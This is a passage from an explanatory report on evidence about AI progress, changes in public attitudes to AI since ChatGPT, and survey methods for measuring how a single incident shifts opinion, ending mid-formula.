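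A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for programmers who had taken part before and 4 per cent less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for this reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the true time saving was probably larger.

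The measured speed-up appears to depend on the choice of tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The estimate for the programmer who gained most was 25 per cent. These estimates cover only the tasks that people submitted, so they don't measure AI's effect on the tasks they kept back.

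Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Speed rose more than value because people use AI for things that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as an attractive dashboard for a small data set. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

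The survey also shows how easily such numbers produce dramatic forecasts. Looking back, respondents put AI's effect at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later. The AI Futures Project's preferred method extrapolates the part of the multiplier above 1, which had grown from 0.3 to 1.0. Another year of growth at that rate would take the multiplier to 4.3, but respondents expected 2.5. Neither forecast is reliable, because the 1.3 estimate comes from memory and the experiment from around that time found a slowdown.

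The experiments and surveys both suggest larger gains in programmers' productivity in 2026 than in early 2025. Epoch AI found further signs of this in OpenAI's public code. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could do unaided in 24 hours, according to estimates Epoch AI made using AI models. None of these studies measures whether more productive programmers lead to faster progress in AI.

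### What a list of firsts can show

In the autumn of 2026 came several mathematical results, any one of which would have been the event of its year. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. An AI-generated proof then showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how the work of multiplying large grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

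These results are excellent evidence about the level of AI capability. Each proof shows that an AI system could produce it, regardless of errors in benchmark scores, and refutes any claim that AI cannot do original mathematics. The results also make it implausible that progress in the field had stalled.

AI solutions to famous open problems are much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving, because people have already solved the easier problems and only those that mathematicians haven't managed to solve remain. If AI's ability started at zero and rose by one point a year, and the remaining problems had difficulties between 10 and 11, AI would solve none of them for ten years and all of them in the eleventh. This would look like an explosion in ability even though AI had improved at a constant rate.

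Programmers have described a similar shift. Willison (2026) called two models from November 2025 an inflection point, where small improvements passed a threshold that made many harder coding problems solvable.

The timing of announcements adds to the impression of acceleration. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on a single day, 6 October. Companies can also choose how much computing power to use on famous problems, and a list of successes leaves out the failed attempts. Estimating a rate would require a list of problems chosen in advance and a record of every attempt and its cost.

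Matrix multiplication comes closer to this because it has a numerical record. The best known exponent fell from about 2.807 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024, and then to 2.25. The last step equals about 15 years of progress at the average rate from 1969 to 2024, or about a thousand years at the much slower rate from 1990 to 2024. Either way, it was a real jump in knowledge about one mathematical problem, but it is little evidence of whether AI itself was improving faster in 2026 than in 2025.

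### Slow diffusion and the economy

The best-known case against extreme acceleration mostly concerns what happens after a model is built. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They treated progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages, each with its own speed. The later stages depend on training, regulation, liability and the redesign of work.

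Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Large gains came only after owners had rearranged buildings and production around many small motors. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, since answering bar exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

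Economic data from 2026 are consistent with this. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small for such large investment because most of the money is spent on imports, and GDP counts only domestic production. These figures mainly measure the effect of spending on AI. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using it "debatable and not large".

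One reply is that AI capability can improve quickly even while adoption is slow. For example, a model can improve tenfold in a year while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy the previous year's version. GDP is therefore a poor test of whether capability is accelerating, though it is a good test of whether the acceleration has changed most people's lives.

Believers in a feedback loop have a stronger reply, which is that the loop needs AI to spread through only a handful of companies. Those companies build the tools and need no outside approval to use them. Within a year, OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to using thousands of dollars' worth a day. Factories had no comparable loop, because better motors did not design the next generation of motors.

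This answers the argument about adoption but not the one about judgement. In METR's November tests, models remained weaker at open-ended research work than at coding, and Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America. If choosing the right experiment stays hard to automate, the loop will be limited by how fast people can work, even inside the AI companies.

The small economic effect so far is also weak evidence for either side about the future. If AI now added 0.1 per cent to productivity and the effect doubled every year, it would reach 0.8 per cent after three years, still within the range that economists argue over, and 12.8 per cent after seven. A technology that spread slowly and levelled off at 1 per cent would look almost the same for the first three years.

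## How have attitudes to AI changed since ChatGPT?

Most surveys that asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release found people warier of AI afterwards. In the United States, where the timing is clearest, concern rose sharply between December 2022 and August 2023 and has stayed at about the same level since, except among young Americans, who have become much more negative since 2024. It is harder to say how much of this change ChatGPT caused.

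### Surveys from before and after the release

The most detailed comparison comes from Switzerland, where Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 adults between 20 January and 12 February 2022, and another 1,488 between 26 July and 22 August 2023. Both groups read the same definition of AI and considered seven decisions that an AI might make, such as whether to grant a loan, diagnose an illness or release a prisoner. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent. The share who wanted a human to decide without any AI involvement rose from 18.0 to 25.5 per cent.

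The increase in opposition came from outright rejection, which rose by 6 points. Total opposition, which also includes people who found AI "rather unacceptable", rose by 5 points, from 47 to 52 per cent. Average acceptance fell significantly in four or five of the seven scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Among women it fell significantly in five scenarios, but among men only in the one about loans. The views of people with university degrees changed little, while people with less education became more critical.

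None of the seven decisions involved a chatbot, and the definition of AI mentioned voice assistants and facial recognition but nothing that writes text. If ChatGPT caused the change, it must have affected attitudes to very different uses of AI. That is possible, since 96 per cent of the second group had heard of ChatGPT and 45 per cent had tried it.

Researchers tracked how individual attitudes changed in Denmark by asking the same 5,899 people in spring 2022 and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40 to 35 per cent, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent. A fifth of the participants had used ChatGPT by 2024. Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29 per cent of ChatGPT users saw mainly benefits in 2024, compared with 14 per cent of non-users. Among people who already had an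 opinion in 2022, users were no more likely than non-users to become more positive or more negative, but they were less likely to become unsure.

People chose whether to try ChatGPT, and those who did already had more favourable views of AI. In 2022, 62 per cent of future users saw mainly benefits, against 35 per cent of the others. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes (the participants were about 65 on average, and about half had diabetes), but they couldn't adjust for curiosity about technology. The unsure people who tried ChatGPT may therefore have been those most likely to warm to AI anyway. But the results don't suggest that using ChatGPT made people more negative about AI. Attitudes worsened among both users and non-users, but less among users, so bad experiences with the chatbot can't explain most of the shift.

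Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, but also cared more about the welfare of AI systems themselves, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). The paper uses the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, ran once in 2021 and twice in 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In the same year, only 23 per cent trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, according to the institute's summary, *Public opinion on AI safety*. Neither figure shows how much opinion had changed.

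*Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compares American adults in the same two years. People agreed more strongly in 2023 that AI with broadly human abilities was possible, and objected more strongly to giving it the same rights as humans. But they weakly favoured building it in both years, with no statistically significant change. Americans therefore seem to have felt more threatened by AI without clearly turning against its development.

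Politicians' views changed more than the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The share expecting a positive effect fell from 37 to 22 per cent, while the share expecting a negative one rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

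The broadest series comes from the polling company Ipsos, which surveys people in about 30 countries each year. According to Stanford HAI, the share who said that AI products made them nervous rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was the same in 2025. The list of countries has changed, which could explain small movements but probably not a rise of 13 points. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products also grew over the same period, from 52 to 59 per cent, so attitudes to AI can become more positive and more negative at the same time. At least 11 per cent of respondents in 2025 must have agreed with both statements, since the two shares add up to 111 per cent.

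### Was ChatGPT the cause?

The two Swiss surveys were 17 months apart. In that time DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion, GPT-4 and Bard all came out, and in March 2023 a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine also began twelve days after the first survey ended, and Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, collapsed in March 2023. Such events could have reduced people's trust in institutions generally, including those that might use AI to make decisions about them. Baumann and colleagues therefore described the fall in acceptance only as associated with the boom in generative AI.

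Even without those events, two surveys could not show whether a trend had changed. Segmented regression estimates four numbers, and two surveys provide only two averages. Outright rejection of AI in Switzerland may have jumped by 6 points when ChatGPT appeared. It may instead have been rising by 0.37 points a month since long before then, which adds up to the same 6 points over 17 months. Or it may have jumped by 12 points and then fallen halfway back. More surveys from before 2022 would help distinguish these possibilities. A question about an unrelated technology, asked in both years, could serve as a control series.

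A poll taken just after ChatGPT's release narrows down when attitudes changed in the United States. The Pew Research Center (2026), a non-profit polling organisation, has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
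| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT came out and found almost the same level of concern as the November 2021 survey. The 2021 question opened with a short definition of AI, so the two results are not exactly comparable, but they show no sign that concern had been climbing steadily. The change came as a level shift, in which concern rose by 14 points over the next seven and a half months and then stayed within 2 points of that level for three years.

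Judging by the table, the picture generators of 2022 probably had not already alarmed Americans, and ChatGPT probably did not alarm many of them within two weeks. ChatGPT may well have had a delayed effect, because most people heard about it gradually and news coverage of AI grew most in early 2023. But GPT-4, the open letter and other public warnings from AI researchers came in the same seven and a half months. ChatGPT's success probably contributed to some of those events, so even with a perfect survey it would be hard to tell which effects to credit to the chatbot.

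Attitudes changed without people learning much about AI. The American polling company Morning Consult (2023) found that 47 per cent of adults said they had heard of AI and knew a little about it, the same share as in 2021.

### Support for AI development, day by day

Annual polls can usually date a change only to within a year. Jones can be more precise because he surveys 11 new American adults every day. Between 18 April 2024 and 31 May 2026, 8,551 people rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days, close to "somewhat agree", to 0.46 over the last 30, about halfway between "somewhat agree" and neutral.

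Jones gives confidence intervals of about 0.05 either side of these averages, which looks too narrow. His comparison of men and women implies individual answers typically differ from the average by about 1.6 points. With around 330 people in each 30-day period, the margin of error should be about 0.18, so the true fall could be from 0.3 to 0.8 points. Support almost certainly fell, but the size of the fall is less certain than the paper suggests.

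Jones concluded that "narratives of extreme change in AI support are contradicted by this evidence". That is fair, since the average respondent still supported AI development after two years. But the fall of 0.53 points is not trivial, because it is about a third of the typical spread in people's answers. If answers followed a bell curve, someone with average views in May 2026 would have been less supportive than about 63 per cent of respondents in spring 2024.

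Elsewhere in the paper, Jones says that support fell from +1.5 to +0.5 over 25 months, nearly twice the fall between the first and last 30 days. The difference probably arises because support rose before it fell. His segmented regression shows support rising by 0.41 points a year until spring 2025 and then falling by 0.98 points a year. Starting from 0.99, it would have peaked at about 1.4, so a fall from roughly 1.5 to 0.5 fairly describes the drop since the peak, although that drop took 13 months rather than 25.

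The peak estimated by the regression is 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days and an approximate 95 per cent interval from 12 March to 25 May. The bent line explains only about a quarter of the variation in the daily averages. This is no reason to doubt the line, because with just 11 people a day, random differences between respondents would produce most of the variation even if the line were exactly right.

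The date alone is not enough to identify a cause. Between 12 March and 25 May 2025, OpenAI released a popular new image generator and the reasoning model o3, the AI 2027 scenario was published, and the American government announced sweeping tariffs that made share prices fall sharply. Any of these might have affected support for AI, and so might something that nobody noted at the time. A single shocking incident would more likely have caused a sudden drop, but support declined for more than a year. It may have levelled off gradually before falling, in which case opinion did not turn on a particular day.

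The reasons people gave suggest some more gradual causes. Nearly 6,000 respondents explained their answers in writing, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold a year. Public arguments about data centres may have contributed to the decline, though people sometimes use a familiar argument to justify an opinion they already hold.

Support also changed at different rates in different groups. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggested that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in government. He also suggested that Democrats may worry about AI because it was increasingly associated with Elon Musk, who was then close to the Republican president. The survey data are not enough to tell which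 explanation is right.

Age made a larger difference to the trend. The yearly decline in support was about 0.09 points smaller for each extra decade of age, so support fell about 0.37 points a year faster among 25-year-olds than among 65-year-olds. Jones recruits people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and only about 5 per cent of his respondents were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. The overall fall would probably have been smaller in a sample with a representative share of older people.

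Jones predicted that average support would be 0.01 in December 2026 and would turn negative in 2027. If support continues to fall from its last 30-day average at the rate seen since April 2025, it will be about −0.1 in December, compared with about 0.3 if it follows the slower average trend since the survey began. The December results will help show whether the steep decline has continued.

### Young Americans and the polls of 2026

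Polls with more representative samples partly confirm this. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Jones's series also shows attitudes improving until 2025 and then worsening. Two surveys with different questions and recruitment methods are unlikely to share that pattern by chance, so the downturn after spring 2025 is probably real.

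The trend in Gallup's figures also depends on the starting year. Hostility to AI rose sharply from 2025 to 2026, but this only brought it back to its 2023 level.

Pew's overall figures hardly moved in the same period, with concern rising from 50 to 52 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026. One reason may be that Pew's question offers only three answers, so a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is very alarmed now gives the same answer both times. Jones's seven-point scale can register that change.

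The stable total also hides large movements in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
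| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023. It then rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The sample for each age group is small, so a change of a few points means little, but these changes were larger and continued over several surveys. People under 30 were the least concerned group in every survey up to 2025, but by 2026 they were more concerned than everyone except the over-65s.

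Gallup found the same reversal. In 2023, 30 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40 per cent of all adults. By 2026, 47 per cent of under-30s did, compared with 39 per cent of all adults. The share of under-30s who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 per cent in one year.

Worries about jobs are a likely reason. In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade rose from 62 per cent in 2025 to 75 per cent in 2026. Pew asked about the next 20 years and found a rise from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. Young people starting their careers have more to lose from a shortage of entry-level jobs than people near retirement. But older people also became slightly more pessimistic about jobs without becoming more concerned about AI overall. Among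 Americans aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69 to 72 per cent in Pew's surveys, while the share more concerned than excited about AI fell from 56 to 47 per cent.

Americans are also using AI more while viewing it more negatively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had grown substantially since summer 2024 and that roughly a quarter of adults used chatbots every day. More people expected AI to harm them than to benefit them, and majorities thought it was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published in March, also found that use had risen and views had become more negative, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs.

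This combination casts some doubt on the idea that familiarity makes people like AI. In the Danish panel, unsure people who tried ChatGPT often became more positive, but the participants were mostly in their sixties, were answering questions about healthcare, and had mostly only tried the chatbot. A young American who uses one every day for work or study may find it useful and still worry that it will make getting a job harder.

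### How wording changes the results

In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 42 per cent of Americans said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while 41 per cent disagreed. Pew found that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by five to one. News reports could have used either poll to summarise American opinion of AI.

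The polls asked about different things. Ipsos asked people to weigh up products and services, many of which they use and can judge from experience. Pew asked how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, which prompts them to think about where society is heading. Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 38 per cent did.

Second Raven tested the first of these explanations in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* On 30 October 2025, it asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question, then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about when they answered. Most had thought only about how AI affected individuals, for example by saving them time. The other 36 per cent had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance.

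| What people considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

If this difference is causal, public opinion could change without anyone revising their view of a particular benefit or harm. Suppose news about job losses raised the share of people who think about society from 36 to 60 per cent, and the additional people answered like those who already did. Overall agreement would fall from about 51 to 43 per cent. But the difference may not be causal. The interviewer asked for reasons only after people had answered, so those who already disliked AI may have mentioned jobs and surveillance to explain their answer.

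Second Raven's result also differs from Ipsos's, even though the question was the same. Only 20 per cent of its respondents disagreed, about half the share in the Ipsos poll. Opinion is unlikely to have improved that much between spring and October 2025, when Jones's survey shows support falling. Differences in the samples may partly explain the gap. So may the choice of answers, since 30 per cent of Second Raven's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 17 per cent in the Ipsos poll.

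In 2026, 52 per cent of Americans told Gallup that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9 per cent said that it did more good. Because so many people chose the middle option, the 9 per cent figure does not mean that the other 91 per cent oppose AI. Without that option, many of the people who chose it would have had to pick a side, and reported support would have been much higher.

Small differences in survey wording can make trends appear to conflict. The AIMS survey found growing moral concern for AI systems between 2021 and 2023, and 38 per cent of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. Jones and Skiena found growing opposition to AI rights over the same two years, but they asked about giving human-level AI the same rights as a human being. A person can support some legal protection for an AI that suffers and still oppose giving it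 all the rights humans have.

Joining two survey series with different wording can also create a false break. Jones's earlier weekly survey asked "How much do you oppose or support the development of Artificial Intelligence?" The average in April 2022 was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, which equals 0.48 on the later scale from −3 to +3. The daily survey started two years later at 0.99. A chart of both would show support for AI doubling across ChatGPT's release, at a time when Pew found that concern had risen by 14 points.

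Support for developing AI may have risen somewhat, since it is a different attitude from concern about AI in daily life. But the new survey measures agreement with a statement in favour of AI, while the old one offered opposition and support on equal terms. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so the new wording may inflate support. The same chart would show support at 0.46 in May 2026, almost exactly its level seven months before ChatGPT, but that match is no better as evidence than the apparent doubling.

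## How can a survey show that one incident changed opinion?

Surveys often take weeks to complete, and sometimes major news breaks partway through, so some people answer before the event and others after it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their answers measures the event's effect. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, named this method (UESD) and reviewed 44 studies that had used it, on events ranging from terrorist attacks to Nobel prizes.

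The method suits questions about AI because it covers a short period. ChatGPT's release, GPT-4's release and the open letter of March 2023 all fall between the same two surveys in an annual poll. Comparing responses from the fortnight before GPT-4's release with those from the fortnight after would at least exclude ChatGPT's release.

### The two assumptions

Muñoz and colleagues discuss two main assumptions. Excludability means that the interview date affects answers only through the event, so nothing else that influences answers may change at the same time. Ignorability means that the date when a person answers is unrelated to that person's opinions, as if it had been assigned at random.

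The release of DeepSeek's R1 model shows how excludability can fail. R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, a day before the Stargate announcement. Comparing opinion in the week before with the week after would have measured the combined effect of all three events. The fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January, by contrast, was a reaction to R1, so a researcher could count its effect on opinion as part of R1's. But the result would then be a poor guide to how people would react to a similar model if investors stayed calm.

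Companies also choose when to release products or admit mistakes. An AI company might publish an embarrassing safety report the day before a public holiday, when fewer people read the news. The date would not be random, even though the report would surprise the public.

Ignorability often fails because some people are easier to reach. In at least 17 of 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later. Older people and those without jobs tended to answer early. If an event falls in the middle of such a survey, the people interviewed before it tend to be at home more often than those interviewed after it, and the two groups may well disagree about AI.

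Muñoz and colleagues tried the method on the terrorist attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo on 7 January 2015. On a scale from 0 to 10, people interviewed after the attack were 0.88 points more satisfied with the government than those interviewed before it. The later respondents were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to support the governing party. Using only interviews within 20 days of the attack removed most of these differences, but kept only about 300 of the 1,867 respondents. After the researchers weighted the groups to match and allowed for region, the estimated rise was 1.07 points, so the different mix of respondents probably did not cause it.

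### How researchers check the result

The usual first check is balance, which means comparing the two groups on characteristics that the event could not have changed, such as age and education. If the groups differ, researchers can adjust for the differences, as in the French example. But adjusting for characteristics that the event might have changed can bias the result. After a chatbot scandal, for example, some people might stop using chatbots. The remaining users would be the most loyal ones, so comparing them with all the earlier users could wrongly suggest that the scandal made users fonder of AI.

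A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* divides such tests into those that change the outcome, the treatment or the population. For a survey about AI, that could mean:

- a placebo question, on a subject that the incident should not affect, such as nuclear power
- a placebo date, in the middle of the period before the incident
- a placebo population, such as a country where hardly anyone heard about the incident

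Pew Research Center's *When the unexpected happens, what's a survey researcher to do?* (2019) gives an example of a placebo question. Pew was surveying South Koreans by phone when Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un in June 2018. Confidence in Trump was 43 per cent before the meeting and 48 per cent after it. Confidence in Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, who was not involved, was 10 per cent both times. This is evidence against a general rise in confidence in foreign leaders, though Abe was not an ideal comparison because confidence in him was already so low. The unadjusted rise for Trump was not statistically significant, but a regression that adjusted for age, sex and education found higher confidence after the meeting.

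Pew had more trouble in Greece in 2019, where interviewers visited homes region by region and an election took place partway through. Its researchers compared only regions with interviews both before and after the election. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the more general point that even when an event surprises everyone, the people interviewed before it can live in different places from those interviewed after it.

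To check for other events, a researcher has to read the news from those days, and search data can show which stories people noticed. The researcher should also check that people had heard of the incident. Muñoz and colleagues suggest looking at whether more respondents name a related problem as important. In the daily survey of support for AI, most respondents explain their answers in writing, so the researcher could count how many mention the incident.

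Published studies have often skipped these checks. Of the 44 that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 tested balance, but only 13 used placebo questions, 11 looked for earlier trends and 6 tried placebo dates. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* measured how often the method finds effects that aren't there, using over 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Standard calculations produced false positives at more than twice the intended rate of 5 per cent, mainly because of changes in who was answering and existing trends in opinion.

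### The four sources of bias

*Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) shows mathematically that the error in a simple before-and-after comparison is the sum of four parts. In the invented example below, an AI system causes a fatal accident in a hospital, and a researcher measures support for AI development on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Part of the measured change | What happens | Points |
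|---|---|---|
| True effect | The accident lowers support | −0.20 |
| Different people answering | Worried people become keener to take a survey about AI | −0.10 |
| Other changes over time | Support was already falling | −0.04 |
| Anticipation | Rumours had lowered support before the news broke | +0.05 |
| Changed misreporting | Some supporters now hide their opinion | −0.06 |
| Total | | −0.35 |

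Each error is small, but together they make the measured fall nearly twice the true one. Errors can also cancel out, so a plausible result doesn't prove that the comparison was sound.

The −0.04 for other changes is realistic. At the daily survey's rate of decline since spring 2025, support falls by 0.04 points between the middle of one fortnight and the middle of the next. An event such as an election or a stock market fall could cause a larger change from one week to the next.

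Anticipation matters most for product launches. OpenAI's chief executive talked about GPT-5 for months before its release in August 2025, so some people had probably adjusted their views in advance. Whether this biases the comparison depends on which alternative to the launch is being considered. There is no bias if the alternative is a last-minute postponement, because the build-up would still have happened. But if the alternative is that OpenAI never planned GPT-5, there would have been no build-up, so the answers from before the launch already contain part of the effect.

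Muñoz and colleagues advised using the method only for events that people could not foresee. Bertoli and colleagues objected that most events are foreseeable in some ways and surprising in others. People may know a model's launch date, for instance, without knowing how good the model will be.

A change in misreporting is harder to detect because people's answers change while their opinions stay the same. After reports that a chatbot had harmed a child, some people might hesitate to admit that they still support AI. This problem is probably smaller in an online survey than in one conducted by an interviewer.

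Bertoli and colleagues define the effect as an average over everyone who lived through the event, including people who never heard of it. By this definition, most AI incidents have small effects. If 40 per cent of people hear about an incident and it lowers their support by 0.5 points, average support falls by 0.2 points.

### Which survey design works best?

Quotas set how many people of each kind a survey must include, for example how many women over 65. In a single survey, the quotas for people who are easy to reach fill up first, so if an incident happens halfway through, the people interviewed before it are different kinds of people from those interviewed after it. A researcher can prevent this by setting the same quotas for each period, but doing so can also make the bias worse.

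Suppose the quotas leave room for only half of the people who are willing to answer. Among those included, the people available after the incident are 0.2 points more favourable to AI than those available before it, for reasons unrelated to the incident. Among those turned away, the later people are 0.2 points less favourable. These differences would cancel if the survey included everyone willing to answer, but the quotas leave an error of +0.2 points in the estimated effect of the incident.

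Quotas can also hide a difference between the groups surveyed before and after an incident. If a survey company struggles to find enough older men after the incident, it may offer them more money. The two groups would then match on age and sex, but the later one would include more men who answered only for the money, which a table of demographics wouldn't show.

A rolling cross-section avoids most of these problems by inviting a fresh random group every day. Some error remains because not everyone is equally available before and after the event. Someone on holiday in the first week, for example, can answer only in the second. The daily AI survey comes close to this design. It draws each day's respondents at random from a pool of about 90,000, but they are volunteers who choose when to log in and take a survey.

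In a panel survey, the same people answer questions before and after the incident, so differences between people cannot explain a change. But the first interview can affect the second. Some people repeat their old answers to seem consistent, which hides real change. Others start paying attention to AI because of the survey. Longer gaps between interviews reduce these effects but leave more time for other events to influence opinion.

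Bertoli and colleagues proposed the dual randomized survey, which avoids asking anyone the same questions twice. If an AI company has announced a launch date, for example, a researcher could recruit 4,000 people and, in the week before the launch, give a random half a survey about AI and the rest one about travel. In the week after, the two halves swap surveys. The AI answers from before and after the launch therefore come from random halves of the same group. The comparison can still be biased if one survey discourages more people from returning than the other, or if the first survey's questions affect answers to the second.

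The dual randomized survey is less statistically precise than a panel because each person provides only one answer about AI. Bertoli and colleagues simulated an event that raised answers by 5 points on a scale from 1 to 100, with a fifth of panel members repeating their old answers. Those repeated answers lowered the panel's estimate to about 4 points, however many people took part. The dual randomized survey doesn't have this bias, but chance differences between its halves are large in small samples. It became more accurate than the panel at about 3,500 people. When fewer than 10 per cent of panel members repeated their answers, the panel was more accurate even with 10,000 people.

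| Design | Who answers before and after | Main weakness | Use for an unannounced incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Different people, matched on a few traits | Hidden differences; errors may no longer cancel | Only if interviews were already under way |
| Rolling cross-section | Fresh random groups | Some people are available on only one side | Yes |
| Panel | The same people | The first interview affects the second | Only if a wave had recently finished |
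| Dual randomized survey | Random halves of one group | Unequal dropout; smaller effective sample | No, the date must be known |

For most AI incidents, a rolling cross-section that is already running is the best choice. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining this approach with panels. If an incident happens during a round of panel interviews, earlier rounds can show whether the people who answered before it already differed from those who answered after it.

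### Why regression discontinuity in time often fails

Regression discontinuity compares cases just either side of a cut-off, such as pupils who narrowly passed or failed a scholarship exam. When the cut-off is a moment in time, the analyst fits one line to the answers given before the event and another to those given after it, then measures the gap between the lines at that moment. The method is like a segmented regression used only to measure the jump.

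The method requires everything except the event to change smoothly around the cut-off, and Bertoli and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in surveys. People who answer on a Friday afternoon differ from those who answer on a Saturday, so an incident on a Friday night would coincide with a sudden change in who responds. Survey respondents can often choose exactly when to answer, whereas pupils taking an exam cannot choose to score just above the pass mark.

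Measuring only the gap at the cut-off can also miss an effect that builds up over time. Most people did not hear about ChatGPT on the day of its release, and American concern about AI had hardly changed two weeks later. A regression discontinuity at 30 November 2022 would probably have shown no effect, even if ChatGPT caused much of the rise in concern over the following months.

Finally, the gap between the ends of two fitted lines is less certain than the difference between two group averages. If answers are spread evenly over time, its margin of error is about twice as large. In the Charlie Hebdo example, the difference in averages was statistically significant, but the immediate jump was not when Muñoz and colleagues fitted separate slopes to the interviews within 20 days.

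The blog post *Regression Discontinuity and Event Studies in Time Series* (2017) describes event studies, which researchers also use for share prices, as an older alternative. An event study compares a whole period with a forecast, which allows effects to build up, but the result is only as accurate as the forecast.

### How large a shift could the daily AI survey detect?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two groups of n people each, the smallest shift they can detect with that power is about

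2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

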